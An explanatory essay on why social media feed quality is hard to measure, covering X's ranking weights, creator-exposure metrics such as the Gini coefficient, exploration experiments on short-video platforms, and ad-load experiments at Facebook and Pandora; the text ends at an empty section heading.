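# Why the quality of a social media feed is hard to measure

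## How feeds are ranked and what quality could mean

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app shows a user. The oldest kind, the chronological feed, lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The major platforms now rely mostly on ranking algorithms, which score candidate posts for each user to determine which appear and in what order. Each company builds its own algorithm, and people compare them, saying for example that TikTok's is better than Instagram's or that X's has got worse. They tend to call a feed better if it shows more small creators (accounts with few followers), fewer ads, or less rage content. Rage content means posts that provoke anger or hostility, often towards a political or social group the reader doesn't belong to.

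In July 2026 X, formerly Twitter, changed its ranking to make a user's posts more visible to "mutuals", people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, explained that the ranking had lacked data on mutuals, which left the replies "feeling more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Hutchinson 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). *Twitter Thoughts For You*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, then reported that followed accounts made up 37% of the first 300 items in one user's feed, up from 27%, and called the feed a vast improvement. The feed may have improved, but the 37% only measures who wrote the posts, not whether they were more pleasant to read or whether strangers fought less in the replies.

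### From thousands of posts to one feed

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, compared five platforms and found that they all build feeds in much the same way. Software selects candidate posts, ranks them, and then assembles the feed. X is the easiest platform to use as an example because it publishes the code for its main feed, called For You, and updated that code several times in 2026.

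Building a feed starts with gathering candidate posts. X (2026) says in its documentation that its candidates come from two sources, a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows and a search across the whole platform. In the search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second model does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. The process reduces a few thousand candidates to 35 posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 code. Other companies gather candidates differently. Facebook draws mainly on sources the user has chosen and on what friends have reacted to, while TikTok draws mainly on videos similar to those the user has watched.

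Next, a model estimates the probability that the user will take various actions on each post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author, as well as unwelcome ones such as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August JOPR counted about sixty predictions. All of them are based on the user's past actions. The "not interested" prediction is about the closest thing on this list to a prediction of whether the user will be glad to have seen the post.

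The software then combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X's engineers choose the weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights for August 2026: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose three posts compete for the top of one user's feed.

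| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| A jibe at a politician | 6% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| A guide to fixing a tap | 12% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The jibe, for instance, scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.47, which puts it ahead of the guide and the photo. If the weight on replies is cut to 1, the order becomes guide, photo, jibe, even though the posts and the user are the same.

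JOPR found that the July change adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by mutuals, raising it to 20. If the friend who posted the holiday photo is a mutual, the photo's score rises to 0.57 and it moves to the top. A friend's post that the user is unlikely to reply to gains almost nothing, so the change favours conversation with friends more than friends' posts in general. Negative weights can also change the order. In August the weight for "not interested" was −43.2, so a 0.5% chance of the user tapping it would lower the jibe's score by 0.216. With a reply weight of 5, no mutuals and no such risk for the other two posts, the jibe would drop from first place to last.

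JOPR explains that the report weight of −234 multiplies the chance that this viewer will report the post, and that the formula doesn't include how many reports the post has already had. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by the like weight of 0.5, is therefore wrong. Reports are also rare, so their probabilities are tiny and need a large weight to make any difference. For the same reason, a reply weight ten times the like weight doesn't prove that X values a reply ten times as much.

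The weights also change, so any verdict on "X's algorithm" needs a date. A reply was worth 27 reposts in the version Twitter released in 2023, according to the reading that CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* relays, and five in August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, the user Mick puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, the fifth value for the latter weight since August.

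After computing the sum, the software adjusts the ranking for variety. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The software can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and it also spreads out similar posts.

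Ads are added to the feed last. X's default method separates the ranked posts that are safe for a brand to appear beside from those that are not, then builds groups of posts and ads from the safe ones. This can change the order of ordinary posts, so an ad can affect more of the feed than the slot it fills.

Other platforms score different things. YouTube optimizes for "valued watchtime", which combines a prediction of how long a user will watch a video with a judgement of how much the user will value it. Facebook's formula includes the engagement that might follow if the user reshares the post. TikTok optimizes for time spent.

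### Four families of measure

No log records how much a post was worth to the person who saw it, so companies and researchers use proxies, or measurable substitutes. These proxies fall into four groups.

Engagement and retention are the measures companies watch most closely. Engagement is recorded behaviour: likes, replies, shares, watch time, time spent. Retention is whether users come back, the next day or over weeks and months. Both partly reflect what users get from an app, since people rarely return to one that gives them nothing. But they most directly reflect the interests of advertisers, and through them the platform's, because the platform sells attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the kind of attention a platform seeks depends on how it charges for ads. YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers per view, which rewards long sessions, while Facebook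 and X more often charge for an action such as a click or a purchase, which rewards activity. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) adds that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and that investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences.

A proxy also becomes less reliable once people know about it. Posters who learn that replies bring reach will write posts to attract them. Mick reports that X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, with a note that predicted replies should not count towards a labelled post's ranking. X would not need these labels if replies were a reliable sign of a good post. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

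Creators have a separate interest in how a feed distributes views. Researchers often describe exposure concentration, or how far views gather on a few accounts, with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every creator gets the same number of views and approaches 1 when a single creator gets nearly all of them. Others count how often small creators appear, but the result depends on the cut-off for "small". According to JOPR, X's August code gave a special boost to new posts from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, while Mick's December thread describes a similar boost for accounts under 50,000. An account with 30,000 followers would count as small only under the second rule. Viewers may have no stake in any of this, since a feed can spread its views very evenly over dull videos.

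Ad load, the amount of advertising in a feed, affects the interests of both advertisers and users, usually in opposite directions. It can be defined in several ways that give different results. If a user scrolls past 16 posts and 4 ads, spending ten seconds on each post and two on each ad, ads make up 20% of the items but only about 5% of the time. You can't tell from either figure whether the ads were irritating or whether any of them was useful.

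The remaining measures are users' own reports of their satisfaction, regret, mood and general wellbeing. These come closest to measuring the user's interest as the user sees it. With different questions, self-reports can also measure society's interest. For example, researchers who study affective polarization ask people how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other, and take the difference. Researchers need separate questions for satisfaction and polarization because a person can be content with a feed that makes them despise the other side.

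The jibe at the politician could score well on some measures of quality and badly on others. If it draws eighty replies, it is a success by engagement, and if its author has 300 followers, it is also a success for small creators. But the people who replied may have closed the app in a worse mood than when they opened it.

### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. This is appealing because behavioural data is plentiful and requires no effort from users. People also don't always describe their tastes honestly, since many want to make a good impression.

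An action can have several causes. For example, people reply to posts they love and to posts that infuriate them, and a count of replies mixes the two. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found this problem on X, where the ranking counted outrage as interest and filled feeds with posts that provoked it.

Asking people directly also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute knew of no platform that asks users whether they liked each item after showing it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* lists the reasons companies give surveys a small role: answers are noisy and inconsistent, it is hard to collect enough of them, and frequent interruptions annoy people. Answers to broad questions (would you recommend this app to a friend?) and narrow ones (was this post worth your time?) are also hard to combine.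 So neither the preferences people state nor those inferred from their behavior are simply the true ones. When the two disagree, as they often do, more data won't settle which to believe, so someone has to decide.

### Experiments and the size of an effect

Suppose X raises the weight on replies and satisfaction falls the next month. The change might have caused the fall, but so might something else, such as an election. To separate these effects, companies run randomised tests, also called A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the old version or the new one. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the change or from luck. In a similar test, called a holdout, the company withholds a feature, or ads, from a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else.

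The length of a test can decide its result. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of a change that removes annoying notifications. Daily minutes dip at first, so a product team looking at a two-week test would discard the change. Over months, the same change could raise both satisfaction and retention. Detecting this takes a long-term holdout of twelve months or more. A single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. The version that wins a large batch of tests has also probably won partly by luck, so its measured benefit is likely to be too high.

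Even a well-run test on 1% of users can't show how creators would adapt if a platform changed the ranking weights for everybody. The users in the test still see posts by people who are writing for the ordinary ranking.

Studies report their results on many scales, and to put them side by side researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people:

effect size = (average with the change − average without it) / SD

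If satisfaction is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation (SD) of 20, and a new ranking raises the average from 60 to 62, the effect is 0.1 SD. With bell-shaped answers, that would move a person from the middle of the old distribution to about its 54th percentile. This is a small shift for one person, and a four-in-five chance of detecting it requires roughly 1,600 people in each group. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect far smaller effects, including some too small for any user to notice. Measuring effects in SDs makes their sizes comparable but not their value, so a 0.1 SD gain in time spent does not cancel a 0.1 SD loss in satisfaction.

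### Why comparing platforms is harder still

All these experiments compare two versions of one platform. This method can't test the everyday claim, which compares two platforms, because nobody can randomly assign the public to TikTok or Facebook for life and hold everything else equal. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that independent agencies can crash-test a car and publish the result, but no one outside the large social media companies can collect the outcome data that would show how their feeds differ.

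An outsider comparing TikTok with Instagram sees only the whole products, which differ in more than their ranking algorithms. People choose their apps, so the users differ. The supply of posts also differs, and an algorithm can only rank what somebody has uploaded. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, which gives an exact viewing time for every item. In a feed that scrolls as a list, a person can enjoy reading a post and generate very little data showing that they did. Time spent and likes per post therefore don't mean the same thing in the two formats. The apps also differ in how much advertising they show and what advertisers pay for. To attribute a difference between the apps to the algorithm alone, someone would have to put TikTok's ranking inside Instagram and leave Instagram's users, videos, screen and ads unchanged.

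## Small creators on TikTok, Reels and Shorts

People who say TikTok's algorithm is better than Instagram's often mean that someone with no followers can post a video on TikTok and find an audience. This makes the feed better only if unknown accounts do have a better chance there and viewers benefit as a result. There is much more evidence on the first point than on the second.

### What the companies say about follower counts

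In its public explanation of the For You feed, which dates from 2020, TikTok (2023) says that neither an account's follower count nor its past hits are "direct factors" in ranking. A large following can still help a video indirectly. TikTok acknowledges in the same passage that a video from a large account will probably get more views, because more people already follow it. Those followers are also likely to watch to the end, and TikTok treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. TikTok adds that it deliberately shows people some videos without many likes, partly to learn what else might be popular.

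According to Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences* (2024), the company used to rank recommended reels mainly by how an account's own followers responded, so the largest accounts often got the most reach. Under the new method, Instagram shows every eligible reel to a small audience, whether or not those people follow the account. It then shows the best performers to a slightly larger audience, and repeats the process. Instagram also announced a ranking input that favours smaller creators, but didn't give a follower cut-off for "smaller".

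A year later, Instagram said that the staged testing was fully in place and that many creators were getting more views, as Social Media Today reported. But it also said that people were watching more video overall. If total viewing grows by 20%, every creator can get 20% more views while the biggest accounts keep the same share.

YouTube tells creators that it relies more on fresh data for each video than on past results, and that it tries to give as many videos as possible a chance. It also warns that repeatedly posting videos people don't respond to can hurt a channel over time. ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* reports an interview in which YouTube's Todd Sherman described Shorts algorithms that look for a "seed audience". When nobody has watched a channel yet, parts of the system match the video's topic to viewers' tastes, according to Todd Beaupré,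 whom PPC Land identifies as YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery. OutlierKit's *How YouTube Recommends a New Channel With No History* quotes him as saying that if the first viewers aren't interested, "maybe that video just won't get more impressions".

All three companies describe roughly the same process, a small trial followed by a larger one. A trial is a real opportunity, but none of these statements gives the share of new accounts that get past the first one.

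### Measuring who gets the views

The Gini coefficient compares every creator's views with every other creator's:

Gini = (sum of |Vp − Vq| over all pairs) / (2 × K × total views)

Here Vp and Vq are the views of two creators, K is the number of creators, and the sum counts each pair twice. Suppose five creators get 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 views in a week. The top creator has 95 more views than each of the other four, and counting those four pairs twice gives a sum of 760. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so the Gini is 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.8 for five creators.

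Suppose the same five people post for five weeks. If one creator wins every week, the other four reach almost no one. The totals are 480, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the Gini for the whole period is still 0.76. If a different creator wins each week, all five have a hit and finish with 100 views, so the Gini for the whole period is 0. The weekly Gini is 0.76 throughout in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

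You need to measure turnover among the top creators to tell whether a feed has one permanent winner or a rotating one. For example, you could measure the share of this week's top creators who weren't at the top last week, which is 0% with a permanent winner and 100% with a new winner every week. High turnover can also be bad for creators. If the feed made a different random person famous each day, turnover would be 100%, but nobody would stay famous long enough to make a living.

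Another common measure is the share of views that goes to the top 1% of creators. It has the same problem with time as the Gini, but it's easier to understand. Twitter researchers Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) compared the two, along with several other measures that economists use for income, in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*. They counted the views, likes, replies and other responses received by each of more than 100 million people who had posted in August 2021. For every type of response, the Gini was above 0.95 and the top 1% of these people received more than 70% of the total. The researchers preferred the top share because it separated different distributions more clearly and because few people have a sense of what a 0.02 change in a Gini means.

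*Shorter Is Different* (2024) compared views in the first week after release on two Chinese platforms, Kuaishou, a short-video app, and Bilibili, which carries longer videos. The Gini coefficients were almost the same, at 0.977 for Kuaishou and 0.959 for Bilibili, but the top 0.1% of videos took 58.8% of the views on Kuaishou and 28.9% on Bilibili. By these figures, views were more concentrated on the short-video app, which contradicts the view that short video spreads attention around. The figures are for videos rather than creators, though, so different people may have had the hits each week.

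The Gini also depends on which creators are counted, so researchers with different inclusion rules would get different results from the same platform. Adding five creators with no views to the original example raises the Gini from 0.76 to 0.88, even though the other creators' views haven't changed. Lazovich and colleagues included authors with no views, but only if they had at least one follower and Twitter had selected at least one of their posts for display.

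All of these measures describe creators. A viewer might care more about the share of their own feed that comes from accounts below some stated size, and that share can stay the same while the number of views each small creator gets changes greatly. Say a million viewers each watch 100 videos a day, ten of them from accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers. Small accounts then get 10 million views a day between them. With the same 10% share of each feed, those views could give 10,000 accounts a useful audience of 1,000 each, or 10 million accounts one view each.

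### What outsiders have found on TikTok

In 2025 The Washington Post analysed six months of viewing history from about 1,100 TikTok users. On average, only 10% of the videos they saw came from accounts they followed, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The other 90% includes videos from any account the viewer didn't follow, whether it belongs to a film star or an unknown creator, so it doesn't measure how much reach small creators get.

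On Twitter, recommended posts from accounts the reader didn't follow favoured large accounts. Lazovich and colleagues found that views of these posts were more concentrated than views of posts from followed accounts. The gap was widest among authors with few followers and almost disappeared among those with very many. The researchers think this happened because many recommendations travelled through the follower network. A new follower adds one reader for ordinary posts, but also a route to all of that follower's own followers, which increases large accounts' advantage. TikTok relies less on who follows whom, so the result may not apply there, but it shows that a feed can be full of posts from strangers and still favour large accounts.

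Pew Research Center found that 10% of the creator accounts US adults follow on TikTok have more than a million followers, while 42% have between 50,000 and 499,999. Pew didn't count accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, so accounts as small as those X's ranking boosted in August, which had under 1,000, would all be missing. And if followed accounts supply only a tenth of what people watch, these figures describe only a small part of the feed.

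Several studies compare a video's plays with its author's follower count. *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a study of TikTok videos about a political rally and a comparison set, found a correlation of 0.48 between plays and followers, and 0.86 between plays and likes. It concluded that each video wins attention individually, mainly through engagement. The correlation with likes is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people can only like a video they have seen, so more plays lead to more likes. The correlation with followers is more informative, because it shows that follower count leaves much of the variation in plays unexplained. Still, few videos reached a large audience. 86% had 1,000 plays or fewer, and the top 1% took 76% of all plays.

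More recent samples are also heavily skewed towards a few hits. *SILC* (2026) found this in the play counts of videos watched by 100 regular TikTok users, who donated their viewing histories. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) studied creators with between about 19,000 and 9.1 million followers. A small number of viral videos pulled the average up to 270,342 plays, nearly ten times the median of 28,400, so the average greatly overstates the reach a creator can expect from a typical video.

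Views per follower can be a misleading way to compare how platforms rank videos. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) found that popular science creators got 0.25 views per follower on TikTok and 0.21 on YouTube. This small difference may have little to do with ranking. YouTube is over a decade older than TikTok, and it says that people often stay subscribed to channels they no longer watch. These old subscriptions lower the ratio regardless of the algorithm. The accounts in the sample also averaged 1.4 million followers on TikTok and 7.3 million on YouTube, so the comparison doesn't apply to unknown creators.

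Better public data would help only up to a point. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded the public counters of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, which is about as complete as outside data gets. But a play counter doesn't show how many people TikTok offered the video to. If a video gets few plays for the size of its author's following, TikTok may have held it back, or the followers may have lost interest.

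Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok from the viewer's side in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*. In the summer of 2024 they ran 42 automated accounts (bots), each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. Each bot liked and rewatched videos that matched its interest and followed their creators. It swiped past other videos after 5 to 10% of their length. The bots went through 128,148 videos, counting repeats. On average, TikTok began to show noticeably more matching videos after about 66 videos for the gaming bots and 140 for the food bots. By the end, gaming videos made up 67% of the videos the gaming bots had seen.

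As the feeds filled with videos matching an interest, the average number of likes per video fell, which means the feeds moved away from the biggest hits. This is probably the best evidence in TikTok's favour, because it suggests that serving a viewer's interests and showing less popular videos can go together. But Baumann and colleagues counted likes, not followers, and likes don't reliably show how large a creator's following is, since a famous gamer's video has few likes in its first hour and an unknown cook's one hit may have a million.

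They also had trouble finding a baseline. They wanted to use bots with no interests, but TikTok detected and removed those bots. Instead, they compared each bot's feed with its own early feed and with the feeds of bots that had the other interest. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* argues that no baseline is neutral, since nobody can say how many people ought to see a given post. A claim that TikTok "amplifies" small creators therefore needs a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, a random one or last year's algorithm.

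Findings from bot studies also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. Small changes in the bots' topics or habits also changed the results. Following an account didn't seem to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary users, and Baumann and colleagues ran their bots in a web browser, so some of the follows may have had no effect.

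### Testing videos that have no record

A ranking algorithm has no past responses to a new video on which to base its predictions. If it only shows videos with good predictions, a new one may never get the responses that would improve its prediction. The remedy is exploration, which means showing some videos of uncertain appeal to learn how viewers respond.

Exploration on this scale would mean showing people many dull videos. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected every post it could find from one hour in April 2024 and estimated that users posted about 269 million times that day. TikTok doesn't say how large its first trial audience is. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform that gives each new video about 100 showings, then about 500 to a wider audience if it does well. At 100 showings per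 post, TikTok would need about 27 billion trial showings a day. Zhang and colleagues put TikTok's audience at 1.9 billion people a month, so each person would see about 14 trial videos a day on average.

An ordinary A/B test of exploration, the practice of showing users untested videos, tends to count the bad videos and miss the benefit of finding good ones. Suppose users in the experimental group see five untested videos a day, of which four are bad and one is excellent. Their responses give the excellent video a good record, and the ranking starts showing it to everyone, including the comparison group, because both groups draw on the same library of videos. Both groups then benefit from the discovery, but only the experimental group had to see the four bad videos, so exploration looks like a mistake when the company compares them.

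*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that avoids this. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, ran it on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users. They randomly split both users and videos into an experimental group and a comparison group, keeping each creator's videos together. Users could see only the videos assigned to their own group, so a discovery in one group could not affect the other.

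If 5% of users had to explore the whole library, each video would get much less exploration than it would if the whole platform adopted the change. Su and colleagues therefore gave 5% of the users 5% of the videos, which keeps the amount of exploration per video about the same.

In the experimental group, the feed reserved some slots for new videos and for older ones with few positive responses. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to those slots and had to compete in the normal ranking. The researchers counted only what happened after that, because otherwise they would have been measuring the exposure they had given the videos themselves.

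| Positive responses after leaving the reserved slots | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

These effects are large even at the highest level. About 50% more creators reached it in the experimental group. The gap between the groups also widened over time, because creators in the experimental group went on to make more videos that found an audience. A test that splits only users can't detect this, since both groups of users see each creator's videos.

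The table also shows that a Gini coefficient can be a poor measure of opportunity. Above 10,000 responses, the number of videos rose by roughly the same proportion at every level. A Gini calculated for those videos alone would barely change, because their relative shares of the responses would be about the same. A platform could therefore give 50% more videos a real audience and look no more equal by this measure.

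### Whether viewers gain

Spreading views evenly doesn't make a feed worth watching. *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2020) illustrated this with simulated recommendations of jokes. Recommending only jokes that each user would like gave a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of about 0.4, and random recommendation gave a lower one. Some jokes are funnier than others, so a system that serves its users well will recommend them somewhat unequally. But most real methods gave a Gini above 0.4, so a platform's views may still be more concentrated than good recommendations require.

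Some researchers build the trade-off into the ranking. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one method that scores a ranking on how well it suits users and how evenly it spreads exposure among producers, then adds the two scores. An extra view counts for more when it goes to a producer with 10 views than when it goes to one with 10 million. This is a reasonable way to treat producers, but someone still has to decide how much relevance viewers should give up for more even exposure.

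Concentration may also matter for social reasons. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) looked at posts by 174,000 Twitter users during 2021 and found that when views were more unequal overall, the gaps by gender, race and age tended to be larger. Those gaps matter to the people posting, and perhaps to everyone, but they aren't evidence that readers enjoyed the feed less.

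In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, giving creators an AI planning tool changed their results slightly without benefiting viewers. The Gini coefficient for views fell from 0.953 to 0.942, while average watch time stayed at about 9.7 seconds. However, the change in the Gini was no bigger than the variation between runs, and simulated viewers can only behave as their designers expect.

The better argument for exploration is that viewers benefit later, when the library has more good videos. Su and colleagues tested this by hiding a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. Each user lost a different, fixed set of videos, but the ranking still had as many candidates to choose from as before. The researchers counted "satisfied daily active users", the people who visited each day and who, according to a model trained on survey answers, would call their experience satisfying.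 The count fell, it fell further when more videos were hidden, and the loss grew over the four weeks.

They also found that data from exploration improved the ranking model. They trained one model on data from the normal feed and another on data from a feed with exploration, then used each to run the normal feed for a separate group of users. Users of the second model were more satisfied, and the difference was still growing after three months, so a two-week test would have shown only the beginning of the effect.

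In a third experiment, Su and colleagues tried a milder kind of exploration. For each video, the software drew a random score from a range of plausible scores instead of using its best estimate. That range is wide for new videos, so they occasionally get a high score. This increased the number of videos passing 100 positive responses by only 5.3%, compared with 119% for the reserved slots. But the number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks in an ordinary user-side test, which should be biased against exploration. Users also responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

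Together these results are good evidence that some exploration is worth its downside for viewers, at least on this platform. But the argument has a gap, because the reserved slots added videos that had struggled to get noticed, while the smaller-library experiment removed videos at random, including popular ones. Losing a random tenth of all videos could hurt viewers more than gaining a batch of obscure ones would help them. Su and colleagues call the benefit of a larger library a hypothesis and expect the benefit to level off at some size.

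A video qualified for the reserved slots if it was recent or had few positive responses, however many followers its creator had. A new upload from a star with 10 million followers could take the same slot as a first video from somebody with none. The viewers' gains are evidence for trying out new videos, but how much of those gains came from unknown accounts is still an open question.

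## What advertising costs the user: experiments with more, fewer and no ads

People who prefer one app to another often give the ads as their reason. The same idea underlies the legal argument that a free app becomes a worse product when it shows more ads. Two companies have tested the effect by showing randomly chosen users different amounts of advertising, in one case for years. Their results seem to conflict on how much worse off the ads left the people who saw them. It is also harder than it seems to tell which of two feeds carries fewer ads.

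### Ways of counting ads

Imagine two video feeds. Feed A shows one ad for every four 20-second videos, and the viewer skips each ad after two seconds. Feed B shows one unskippable 15-second ad for every nine 20-second videos.

| Measure of ad load | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Ads as a share of items | 20% | 10% |
| Ads as a share of time | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Ads per hour | 44 | 18 |
| Minutes of ads per hour | 1.5 | 4.6 |

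Feed A's ad load is twice Feed B's when measured by items, but less than a third of Feed B's when measured by time. Someone who hates being interrupted might prefer B, and someone who hates waiting might prefer A.

The share of time spent on ads also depends on how long the viewer watches them. Suppose the ads in Feed A last 15 seconds too, and the company improves them so much that the viewer watches every one to the end. Ads now take up 16% of the time instead of 2.4%, even though the feed shows the same number of ads and the viewer likes them better.

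### The Facebook users who saw no ads

In 2013 Facebook began withholding ads from 0.5% of its users. Its software assigns each new account to one of the two groups at random and permanently. People in the ad-free group have never seen an ad in their main feed, though they may see a few elsewhere on Facebook. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the two groups to estimate in dollars what the ads cost users.

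Researchers surveyed Facebook users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a random amount between $5 and $100. Facebook then made the offer for real to a small random share of those who said yes. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would need at least $40 to give up Facebook gains by accepting $50 and loses by accepting $30.

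Nobody had to name a price. The researchers worked it out from how many people refused each amount:

ln(share refusing / share accepting) = a + b × ln(offer)

Here b is negative, because fewer people refuse a larger offer. When half refuse, the left side is zero, so the median price is e^(−a/b). The researchers estimated a and b for users with ads and for users without.

The median value users placed on Facebook was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference of about 90 cents is small enough that it could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. The researchers also found no significant difference within any region, or among light, medium or heavy users.

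A possible loss of $3 is less than a tenth of what the typical user would want for giving up Facebook, but it is close to Facebook's average revenue at the time, which was $3.18 per user per month worldwide. The results therefore don't rule out that ads cost the typical user nearly as much as they earned the company.

Judged by time spent, however, ads do make the product worse. In the week before the survey, users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust the dollar figure more, partly because an ad can send people to another site. Someone who taps an ad for shoes and buys a pair spends less time on Facebook but may be glad to have seen the ad. Ads may also replace posts that would have held people's attention for longer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

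The dollar figure also has problems. About 1.2 million people saw the survey invitation, but the analysis included only 53,083 of them, so the researchers had to weight the answers to represent everyone else. People are also unsure what Facebook is worth to them. The survey made a second offer after the first, but answers to it seemed to be biased towards the first amount, so the researchers did not use them. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

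A bigger worry is that a survey of current users misses anyone the ads have already driven away. To check for this, the researchers compared how long people in each group had been on Facebook. The median was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days. On average, users with ads had been there slightly longer, the opposite of what you'd expect if ads were driving people away. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, and it would be better to know what share of the accounts originally placed in each group were still active.

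The experiment also compared only two amounts of advertising, none and the normal amount, so its result can't be used to predict how users would react if Facebook showed twice as many ads. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) warned in an earlier version of the paper that the result doesn't apply to every level of advertising.

### Nine levels of advertising on Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, varied the amount of advertising its listeners heard. It plays songs with audio ads between them rather than showing a feed. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which included almost 35 million listeners and ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016.

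Pandora created nine groups of about 1.8 million people each and kept another 18 million on the usual settings. The groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks that alternated between one and two. These settings allowed 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the group averages ranged only from 2.7 to 5.0 because Pandora couldn't sell every slot and had changed the settings only in its mobile apps.

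In the last month of the experiment, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than people on the usual settings, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Across all the groups, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sign of a point at which listening suddenly dropped.

In the first weeks, 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months, so a test lasting a month or two could have found only a third of the long-run effect. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, found that listening also took over a year to settle in a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users.

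This is probably because people rarely stop listening partway through a session. Goli and colleagues found that only 18% of the lost hours came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. Someone who puts on music for the drive to work will usually sit through one more ad, but may be slightly less likely to open the app the next morning. People take time to notice that a service has become a little more tiresome, and longer to change their habits.

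In the Pandora experiment, a break with two ads reduced listening by about 4.1%, roughly double the 2.0% for a break with one. Listening depended on the number of ads per hour and very little on how Pandora grouped them, though there was weak evidence that listeners preferred short, frequent breaks. So ads per hour is a good measure of ad load on Pandora. It may be a poor one for comparing Feeds A and B, because an ad takes two seconds of the viewer's time in one feed and fifteen in the other.

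Goli and colleagues then asked what they would have concluded without an experiment. They applied standard statistical methods to only the 18 million people on the usual settings, some of whom happened to hear more ads than others. A simple comparison suggested that each additional ad per hour cut listening by 3.5%. Adjusting for age, postcode and past listening raised the estimate to 6.3%, and a more elaborate method, based on how much advertisers wanted to reach each age group in each region, raised it to 11.5%. The true figure was 2.1%, so the more sophisticated methods were less accurate.

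One likely cause is a rule that limits how often a person hears the same campaign. People who listen all day run out of ads, so heavy listening leads to a low ad load, but in the data it looks as if a low ad load leads to heavy listening. If the happiest users of an app see the fewest ads, that could be misread in the same way.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

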